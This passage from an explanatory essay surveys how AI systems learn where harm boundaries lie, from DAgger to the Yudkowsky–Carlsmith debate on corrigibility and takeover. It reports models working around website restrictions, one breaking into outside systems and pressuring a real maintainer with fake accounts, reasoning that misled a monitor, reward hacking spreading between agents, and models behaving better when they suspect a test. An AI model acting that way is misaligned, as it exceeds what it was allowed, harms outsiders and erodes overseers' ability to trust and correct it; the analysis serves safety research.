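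One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that drifts too far falls off. A learner trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the learner never fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a learner trained only on the expert's play sometimes got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from a distance and left it no example to copy. DAgger helped less in a handwriting task, where the program's previous guess was only a small part of its next input, and accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

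A learner has to know what to do against a wall only if it jumps too late. So the region a specification has to cover depends on the learner, much as a controller's critical set depends on its nominal policy. This region also changes during training, because a learner may at first visit many situations that stop mattering as it improves. A developer therefore can't collect a complete set of labels before knowing how the learner behaves.

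DAgger also needs an expert who can judge any situation the learner gets into, and a setting where mistakes do no lasting damage. A game provides both, but a language model agent may take hundreds of steps on the open internet, where an expert may have trouble judging each step and some mistakes affect other people.

### Restrictions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, ran commands on a server, and in other cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During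 Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

An agent that keeps trying after it hits a restriction, rather than stopping, creates situations it would otherwise never face. Tests made up of tasks that go smoothly would include few of these situations.

A harmless action can also become harmful when the setting changes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. An attack that would have been acceptable in the simulation therefore crossed the harm boundary.

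These cases don't show how often such incidents happen in ordinary use. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude might have reached the internet, which is a rate of one incident per 47,000 transcripts. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from other evaluations and from training, found the same three incidents and a fourth, or one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the broader collection contained so many transcripts with little opportunity for such an incident. Neither collection was a sample of ordinary use, and the models in the four incidents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions.

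Anthropic believes this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for the break-ins, but some of the milder actions on websites happened during the company's own everyday use of the model.

### Knowing the boundary and acting on it

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately tests models with internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the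 project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. If this false belief caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary Mythos 5 had just before it submitted the code, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real, and then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether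 it would harm anyone.

After about four additions, on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the explicit prohibition clearly had far more effect than the facts about the maintainer.

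To act safely, an agent has to recognise that an action is harmful and act on that judgement. Mythos 5 could usually recognise harmful actions when asked, but its judgement did not control what it did. More labelled examples near the harm boundary would improve an agent's judgement but might not make the agent act on it. Tests that only ask a model questions would not detect this failure. In Gondil's experiments, models could mostly predict their own refusals, but those were replies to single requests, not decisions in the middle of a long task.

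"Knowing" here means only that the model gives the right answer when asked. It may never reason about the question while working. Models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it continue the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. But a human who uses such assistants would also have that file, so it is not evidence either way. Mythos 5 made more of these invalid arguments than any other model tested, and it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this.

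The researchers also note that every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks, because the maintainer was real, so a model arguing that he was real could use valid arguments and had little need for invalid ones. The growing tendency to call the maintainer simulated is more informative, because it suggests that an agent's judgement, like its situation, can drift during a task.

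Bad reasoning of this kind can also mislead a monitor that relies on the agent's account of its situation, and the monitor may then repeat the agent's mistake. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### The same attack in other models

Six of the seven models in the replay, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

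Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
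| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. The result might be different with an easier target or a more capable model with the same dispositions.

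The low scores of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret. These models suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of runs. If they behaved well because they recognised the test, their scores are weak evidence of how they would behave when they do not recognise one. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. It stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might attack less often if it believed the targets were real.

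The 60% figure, like the result of nine of 43 runs, comes from difficult hacking challenges with the usual safeguards turned off. It doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would attack anyone during everyday tasks such as booking a flight or fixing a spreadsheet.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When several agents work together, each one's situation also depends on what the others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade them to write code specifically to pass a test. An honest agent could submit a correct solution and fail, or report that the task was impossible. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the agents could not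 have learned reward hacking through training during the experiments.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate submitted in the previous round. An automatic checker labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

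Suppose that each agent in a team of 16 has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round. On average, about one will cheat, and there is a 69% chance that at least one does. If 94% of agents cheat after an accepted cheat appears in the record, and 4% cheat otherwise, an average of more than ten will cheat in the second round. Someone who tested the agents one at a time would measure only the 7% rate.

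The first-round rate was 33%, and a follow-up experiment traced most of the increase to a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given it. A small change in an agent's instructions can therefore greatly change how often it cheats, even when the rule against cheating stays in place.

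Rejecting a cheat only partly discouraged other agents from copying it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats in the record also cheated. The effect of the note suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission, and some wrote this in their reasoning. But agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test, which may explain why many copied it anyway.

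Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents submitted honest code. When those 64 stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% at the end.

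Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This gap may overstate how much neighbours influence one another, because some problems may have led to more cheating throughout a network. The experiments in which Vaid changed only the record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

Evidence on whether the habit lasts is mixed. Some agents got a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Their cheating rate was 70% if the first record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% if it had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

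Cheating also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every problem in the experiments had a test that honest code could not pass, so the percentages don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary programming tasks, where most tests presumably work.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can also begin and spread without outside help. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the evaluation system, and its cheat spread through a shared library of successful submissions and later through messages. Some reluctant agents adopted the cheat under competitive pressure, while others objected to it. The agents had a channel for reporting problems, but nobody was actively monitoring it.

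The timing of a warning also matters. In one of Vaid's experiments, 82% of agents cheated after an honest agent's warning if the checker had already accepted the cheat in the record, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and evaluating agents while they can see other agents' graded work. The second recommendation resembles DAgger because it tests agents in situations that agents create. But a tester can include only a sample of those situations, and a team with a different model or checker may create others.

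## Whether a more capable optimiser needs an exact specification

An agent more capable than today's could do things nobody has tested. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has long argued that a powerful enough optimiser will find whatever its specification leaves out, with disastrous results. If he is right, knowing part of the harm boundary is enough only for weak systems.

### Why one omission could ruin everything

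In *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value except boredom. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that wants the feeling of making discoveries and finding love but doesn't care whether either is real. Each lacks only one thing, yet in his view each produces a future worth almost nothing. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would have this effect, but not that every omission would.

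This argument depends on how the components of value combine, as a toy model shows. Suppose an optimiser divides one unit of effort between making experiences pleasant, x, and making them varied, y, and that the value of the result is x × y. An even split is best and gives a value of 0.25. An optimiser that ignores variety puts everything into x and produces a value of zero. If someone stops it at x = 0.6, leaving y = 0.4, the value is 0.24, so mild optimisation of the wrong goal loses little. If value were x + y, every split would give 1, and ignoring variety would lose nothing.

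So the argument requires that the parts of value can't replace one another, that the optimiser maximises fully, and that nobody can correct it afterwards. The argument is also much stronger against a specification that omits part of value than against one that is only imprecise. An optimiser that gives pleasantness somewhat too much weight, by maximising x^0.6 × y^0.4, chooses x = 0.6 and achieves 96% of the possible value.

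### Patching the specification

Developers who notice an omission can add a rule against the behaviour it causes. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a site where Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment, explains why this may not work. In its example, an AI with the goal of making people happy starts by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. As it gets smarter, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on their list, then to paying people to administer heroin. After several more patches, it goes back to taking out the rubbish. Finally, it becomes too capable for anyone to edit and notices that it could alter human brains directly.

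At each round i, the AI's objective U_i has a best available option X_i that people find unacceptable. They add a penalty P_i, and the AI's new best option seems fine. When its range of options grows, the best one becomes X_{i+1}, which closely resembles X_i but falls just outside the penalty. Arbital gives three preconditions for this pattern:

- The AI searches for whatever meets some criterion, so if one option is blocked, its search may find a similar option that meets the same criterion.
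- The options are too varied for anyone to describe all the neighbours of a bad one. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a designer can check every square.
- The designers can't state exactly what they value. Chess is also too complicated to search completely, but a chess program can identify a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching its goal.

The car's controller behaved the same way. When it was barred only from setting 6, it moved to 5.9 or 6.1. Its designers could fix this by forbidding the whole critical set, but that set grows with each new option that scores at least as well as the best safe one.

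In a comment on the page, Paul, evidently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, agrees that maximising a goal with improvised penalties looks doomed, but doubts that sensible people would build such a system. Yudkowsky replies that their real disagreement may be about whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He expects that they will, even if they are designed not to.

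### New options and the first critical try

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky explains why he expects testing to miss the problem. Developers can't train a system by letting it do lethal things and then penalising it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. But a more intelligent system has new options, and a problem that a patch suppressed may return. Some problems may not appear until the system could overpower its makers. If it fails on this "first critical try", as Yudkowsky calls it, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

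Arbital's *Context disaster* compares the situation to drawing from two barrels, where draws from one are informative about the other only if the barrels are similar. People who expect alignment to be difficult would rate the justified surprise at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 10 if good behaviour failed to carry over.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he isn't asking for an AI with exact human values. He would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he claims that current methods won't achieve even this. He used to argue that a near miss would be worthless, and now argues that developers will miss by a wide margin outside the conditions they trained for. The newer claim depends on how well training generalises, which is partly an empirical question.

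### Rejecting dangerous options

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He accepts for the sake of argument that slightly wrong long-term goals, pursued without limit, would produce a nearly worthless future. But he doesn't think anyone should build an AI with such goals.

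Yudkowsky distinguishes two aims. A *sovereign* AI wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so it can safely shape the future without accepting correction. A *corrigible* AI has imperfect goals but doesn't take over. Carlsmith aims for something close to corrigibility, an AI that follows instructions and rejects *rogue* options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He calls an input dangerous if it makes a rogue option available. The AI then has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets.

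This is a form of regional correctness, and developers can shrink the region by limiting what the AI can do. For moderately capable systems, Carlsmith would accept a weaker standard. If a few copies of an AI went rogue on very strange inputs, he thinks the other copies could help deal with them. This standard is closer to average local correctness, and it is acceptable only if a few rogue copies can't do irreparable damage.

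Carlsmith gives several reasons to think that rejecting rogue options tolerates more error than pursuing the right long-term goal. One is that a rule can act as a filter. An honest person makes sure an action is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action. Similarly, recognising a cat in an unusual photograph probably requires a less accurate concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible.

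He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The two concepts could still agree in every case where the AI could seize power. Two people can disagree about what honesty requires in far-fetched examples and still both be trustworthy with money. Even an AI that maximised the schmonesty of each action might behave oddly but have no reason to seek power, because power is mainly useful for bringing about long-term outcomes.

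Finally, an AI with some desire for power may still reject a chance to take it, because it dislikes the means or fears the consequences of failing. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares neglect this because they assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI, in which case even the slightest desire for power would be enough to motivate it.

### What the reply concedes

People will want some AIs to pursue goals such as making money over years. Carlsmith accepts that any rule against dangerous means will get in the way of those goals, which gives the AI a reason to look for a way around the rule. He notes that the argument about unblocked strategies, if it works, applies even to an AI with ideal human scruples, which would look for a scrupulous way to take over. He also thinks absolute prohibitions are a bad idea, so any rule needs a limited weight. Too low a weight means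 the AI will break the rule when enough power is at stake, while too high a weight makes it too cautious to be useful.

The concession about unblocked strategies weakens the comparison with cat photographs. In ordinary use, nobody chooses photographs because a classifier gets them wrong, but an agent that searches for a plan its own filter will pass is like a hostile user looking for gaps. Small chances of error add up over many plans, as they do over repeated jailbreak attempts. If a filter recognised 99.9% of harmful plans and its mistakes were independent, it would almost certainly pass at least one of 5,000 harmful plans.

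The filter's verdicts on the 5,000 plans may not be independent. If it rejects plans for a reason they all share, such as that each would give the AI power over its overseers, it may catch all of them. Carlsmith hopes for something like this when he suggests that developers might instruct an AI to behave corrigibly instead of listing forbidden acts. He would also limit the AI's opportunities so that it has far fewer harmful plans to find.

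Carlsmith concedes that his reply offers no extra comfort about the first critical try. Developers still have to get safe behaviour to carry over from harmless inputs to dangerous ones, and strange motivations make this harder to predict. His reply also doesn't rule out an AI that behaves well in tests to mislead its testers. He suggests making the leap smaller by raising an AI's capability only while it has no rogue options, then testing it thoroughly at its new level before giving it any. The AI would then not gain intelligence and rogue options at the same time. He still regards relying on strange motivations to restrain a superintelligence as extremely dangerous, and he wants earlier systems to help find an alternative.

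### Concepts that stop having a clear meaning

Both sides of the dispute have so far assumed that every input has a right answer for the specification to match. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term *model splintering* for cases where a concept that is well defined in one model of the world stops being well defined in a more detailed one. If all gases behave alike, "a litre of gas" at a given temperature and pressure is a complete description. Once the differences between gases matter, it could mean a litre of nitrogen or of oxygen.

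Moral and legal concepts can splinter too. Once ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, "dead" no longer had one clear meaning. Until doctors and legislators decided what should count as death, it was unclear whether a rule against taking organs from living patients applied to patients in this state.

This differs from an ordinary error outside the training data. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may call a white cat a dog, but people know the right answer and can supply more labels. Asking more doctors about the first ventilated patients would only have recorded the doctors' disagreement. In the notation used earlier, s(x) is wrong about the white cat, but h(x) did not yet exist for the patients.

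No amount of data collected in advance can make a specification correct where h(x) is undefined. Splintering is therefore a reason not to demand an exact specification before deployment. But it is also a problem for Carlsmith, who acknowledges that a rule against lying could stop working if the AI's way of understanding the world changed. Armstrong proposes dealing with these changes as they arise. A sorting robot needs a way to handle the odd objects it meets, which doesn't require a theory of every possible object. This works only if the robot detects that its categories no longer fit and becomes more cautious.

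### When a wrong objective leads to a bad choice

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a condition for when a mismatch between the stated and the intended objective matters. Let G_H(π) be the value of policy π by the intended standard and G_S(π) its score under the specification. The specification is defective if at least one of the policies with the highest G_S is unacceptable. G_S and G_H can differ without affecting any choice. For example, if G_S is always twice G_H, both rank every policy in the same order.

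Here is an invented example with four plans, one of which only a more capable system can find.

| Plan | Intended value | Specified score | Who can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | Both systems |
| B | 9 | 7 | Both systems |
| C | −1,000 | 11 | Both systems |
| D | −1,000 | 13 | Only the more capable system |

The specification overrates plan C by 1,011 points, but this does no harm while the system picks the plan with the highest score, because it picks A. The more capable system picks D under the same specification, and the error about C remains harmless. As in Theorem 6, the outcome depends on whether a bad option scores higher than the best good one.

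Sienicki and Sienicki also prove that an optimiser doesn't need an exact objective. If G_S is within ε of G_H for every available policy, then the policy with the highest G_S is at most 2ε worse, measured by G_H, than the best one. This is because G_S can be at most ε too low for the best policy and at most ε too high for the chosen one. If ε = 3, the chosen policy is at most 6 points worse than the best one.

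This condition is demanding because it applies to "every available policy". Even if the error is at most 3 on every plan that developers have tested, it could be larger on plan D. The specification that omits boredom also fails the condition, because it gives its highest score to a future with no value. An approximate objective can therefore be enough for a strong optimiser, but only if the approximation holds for everything the optimiser could choose. The theorem covers systems that maximise their score, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a trained system may not do this. They also warn that a small average loss can hide a severe outcome if the evaluation leaves out a critical constraint.

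### Are safe policies vanishingly rare?

Yao (2025) makes the much stronger claim in *The Alignment Trap* that perfectly safe policies are too rare for training to find. One of the proofs is based on counting behaviours. If a system can produce N different behaviours and exactly one is safe, the safe share is 1/N. Yao sets N at 2^(2^m), where m measures how flexible the system is. With m = 10, the safe share would be about one in 10^308.

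This count doesn't follow from the paper's definition of m, which is the number of inputs on which the system can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers. Ten inputs allow 2^10 patterns, so the safe share would be one in 1,024. The larger figure would be right for ten-bit inputs, because there are 1,024 of them.

The assumption that only one behaviour is safe is a bigger problem. Yao defines a safe policy as one that never produces a harmful output, and most requests have many harmless replies. Suppose there are ten inputs with four possible replies each. If only one reply to each input is safe, about one policy in a million is safe. If three of the four are safe, 5.6% of policies are safe. If only two of the ten inputs have a harmful reply, and each has just one, 56% of policies are safe.

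With thousands of dangerous inputs, safe policies become extremely rare again, even if most replies to each input are harmless. But rarity alone doesn't prevent training from finding one. For example, there are about 10^23,000 ways to give every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 an answer from 0 to 198, and only one of them gets every sum right. Neural networks can still learn to add, because training doesn't pick functions at random.

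In another proof in the paper, Yao concludes that the safe settings of a neural network have zero volume among all possible settings, arguing that a small change can always push a safe network's safety margin below the required level. But the proof also treats the margin as a continuous function of the settings. A network whose margin is above the requirement must then stay safe under all small enough changes, so it lies in a region of safe networks with positive volume. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies had less than a 1% probability of causing harm. This is an average standard and looser than the theorem's, but some policies met it without any training.

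Yao's better argument for demanding more than a low average error is that a capable system may search for the rare cases where its specification fails. Yudkowsky relies on the same premise.

### What would count as evidence

Yudkowsky would have to give up one of two premises to accept that local knowledge is enough for a highly capable system. One is that such a system will search a rich range of options for the maximum of something. The other is that its first dangerous situation will be very different from anything in its training. For Carlsmith to accept that local knowledge is not enough, he would have to give up the premise that a learned disposition to reject rogue options carries over to dangerous inputs about as well as image recognition carries over to unfamiliar photographs. He says nobody has yet made a good case for the "fragility of corrigibility", the idea that slightly different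 motives, with identical behaviour in training, would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power.

Carlsmith proposes training an AI on one range of options and testing how it chooses among others. This test would bear on the dispute only if it also varied the strength of the search. Experimenters could train models to reject some kinds of simulated rogue option, test them on other kinds, and repeat the test with more capable models that consider more plans. It would support Carlsmith if failures stayed rare as capability increased, and Yudkowsky if they became more common and clustered just outside what training had prohibited.

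Current systems provide some evidence for each side. Carlsmith points out that they follow instructions fairly reliably on new inputs, and that anyone who counts their failures as evidence should also count their successes. But the Claude models that worked around website restrictions instead of stopping look like small examples of the nearest unblocked strategy, though those models were trying to finish assigned tasks.

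No safe experiment can give a model a real chance to take over, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Failures in such experiments would therefore be strong evidence against Carlsmith's view, while successes would be weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky already expects some problems to stay hidden until a system is dangerous, which makes his claim hard to refute before then.

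## Caution where the boundary is unknown

A system doesn't need to know where the harm boundary lies in unfamiliar cases if it has a safe rule for handling them. It can decline to act, ask a person, or keep to options that closely resemble ones people have approved. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut argues that systems in the open world need such a rule. He imagines a coffee-making robot that trained on uncluttered worktops and now finds a vase in its way. Its training data are equally compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so the robot can't find the answer by thinking more about those data. Adding vases to the training data would settle the question only for vases.

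### Staying close to approved examples

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates one such rule with numbers. Someone has a concept in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. Each of these rules fits all seven answers:

| Rule | Numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 and 9^999 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Nine |
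| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | Seven |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Four |

A *conservative concept*, such as the second or third rule in the table, is a simple rule that accepts as few cases as possible. The last rule accepts even fewer, but it is just a list of cases, so it can never accept a new one.

The burrito problem applies this to a powerful AI that has to make a burrito people can safely eat, after seeing five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might allow botulinum toxin, because none of the five other things contained any. If the designers add a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a counterexample, the new rule might still allow ricin and, once they rule that out, radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, they don't have to think of every poison, because the concept excludes anything that differs too much from the good burritos they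 show the AI. It still allows a sixth burrito that isn't a molecular copy of the first five.

The rule has to apply to burritos and not to pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. Arbital extends the idea to plans. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building nanomachines that assemble a burrito. If an unusual step seemed much better than the alternatives, the AI could flag it and wait for the user's approval.

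Conservatism keeps a system near its approved examples, but harmful cases can be near them too. If 7 were harmful, both conservative rules in the table would accept it. Both would also keep rejecting 21 needlessly if the person had meant all odd numbers.

Arbital also raises a more serious objection. If we rely on conservatism to stop a powerful optimiser from doing harm, the definition of "conservative" must have no loopholes, because the optimiser will search for the highest-scoring option the definition accepts. An AI told to make the cheapest acceptable burrito might find one that is cheap because of some flaw the five examples didn't rule out. One proposed fix is to treat an option as unusual if it is the only accepted one with the special property the optimiser is selecting for. But this might exclude everything, because every event the AI plans is special in at least one way: the AI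 planned it.

### Why a penalty on false positives is not enough

In the comments, a reader asks whether a conservative concept is just a simple classifier that avoids false positives, which here means accepting something it should reject. The reply is that every classifier tries to do that, and that the difficulty lies in training data that are ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about. Another commenter suggests writing the idea as a quantity to minimise:

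loss = 100(1 − λ) × false positive rate + (1 − λ) × false negative rate + λ × complexity

Here λ sets the weight given to simplicity. In the number example, this formula picks the wrong rule. "All odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven answers, so both error terms are zero however heavy the penalty, and the complexity term favours it over the longer rules. The penalty applies only to labelled cases. To learn a conservative concept, the formula also needs a term that discourages accepting unlabelled cases, such as a small penalty for each additional number a rule accepts.

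The same commenter suggests that any real difference must involve detecting ambiguity, as in "knows what it knows" learning, where a learner must either answer accurately or output "I don't know."

### A bound on the probability of harm

A system can also represent ambiguity by keeping several hypotheses about what is harmful. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. Following the most alarmed member is safe, but then one member with an absurd theory could veto everything. They therefore follow the most alarmed member whose theory is still plausible.

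To decide which hypotheses are plausible, the system ranks them by their probability given the data so far. It keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If I_α is the set it keeps, and x is a proposed action and its context, then

P(harm | x, true hypothesis) ≤ max P(harm | x, hypothesis i), taken over all i in I_α

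This bound holds at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the probability the system initially gave the true hypothesis. Data generated by the true hypothesis rarely count heavily against it. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ, so it usually stays in the set. The system rejects any action for which the right-hand side of the bound exceeds a chosen threshold.

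In an invented example, a household robot is deciding how to clean an old painting. It began with three equally likely hypotheses. After some observations, it gives 90% to A, that the varnish is sound, 8% to B, that the varnish has cracked, and 2% to C, that the paint dissolves in water. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three. Because each hypothesis started with a probability of one in three, the bound holds with a probability of almost 97%.

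| Action | Harm if A | Harm if B | Harm if C | Weighted average | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust with a dry brush | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Vacuum at low power | 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Wipe with a damp cloth | 0.1% | 5% | 60% | 1.7% | 60% |
| Spray with cleaner | 2% | 30% | 90% | 6% | 90% |

At a threshold of 10%, a robot that used the weighted average would allow all four actions, while one that used the bound would allow only dusting and vacuuming. Lowering the threshold to 1% leaves only dusting, and 0.1% leaves nothing. But A is probably true, which would make vacuuming and the damp cloth as safe as dusting, so a 1% threshold probably blocks two useful actions for no benefit.

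Raising α to 0.05 removes C from the set and lowers the bound for the damp cloth to 5%, so the robot could use the cloth at a threshold of 10%. But this weakens the guarantee, which now holds with a probability of just under 85%.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten options, in which the agent collects rewards for up to 25 turns but dies if any single reward is too high. The agent considered 1,024 hypotheses about how the options' features determined their rewards. When α was close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little, even at looser thresholds. When α was close to 1, the safeguard rejected few actions and the agent often died. Values in between did about as well as the weighted average. Each hypothesis started with a probability of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee would need α below 0.00005, which is low enough that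 the safeguard would reject almost every action.

A risk threshold applied to each action separately can also permit a large total risk. At a threshold of 10%, even a safeguard given the true probabilities allowed many deaths, because an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, dies 93% of the time.

Unlike a fixed rule, the bound can let a system treat tampering with the records of harm as harmful before it has seen any tampering. The hypotheses "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate, and a system with a small enough α keeps both. But the true hypothesis has to be on the list, and nobody yet knows how to calculate the probabilities efficiently for realistic theories of the world. If a neural network estimates the probabilities, the agent may learn to exploit the network's errors.

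### Asking a mentor

Letting the system ask a person questions may reduce this overcaution. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that faces a sequence of situations and can either act or ask a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. The agent's score at each step is its chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and its overall score is the product of these chances, so even a low average risk can lead to a low overall score over many steps.

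The agent needs some way to apply one answer to other situations. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a there, the theorem assumes that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Following the mentor's advice for a similar situation is worse than following its advice for the actual one by at most L times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*. They prove that, under this assumption, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections and lets the correct action in each section be independent of the others. An agent that asks far fewer questions than there are sections has to guess in most of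 them.

The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes do little harm. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm and occasionally asks the mentor for help at random. It also asks whenever no past answer from a sufficiently similar situation supports its proposed action. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm each one does.

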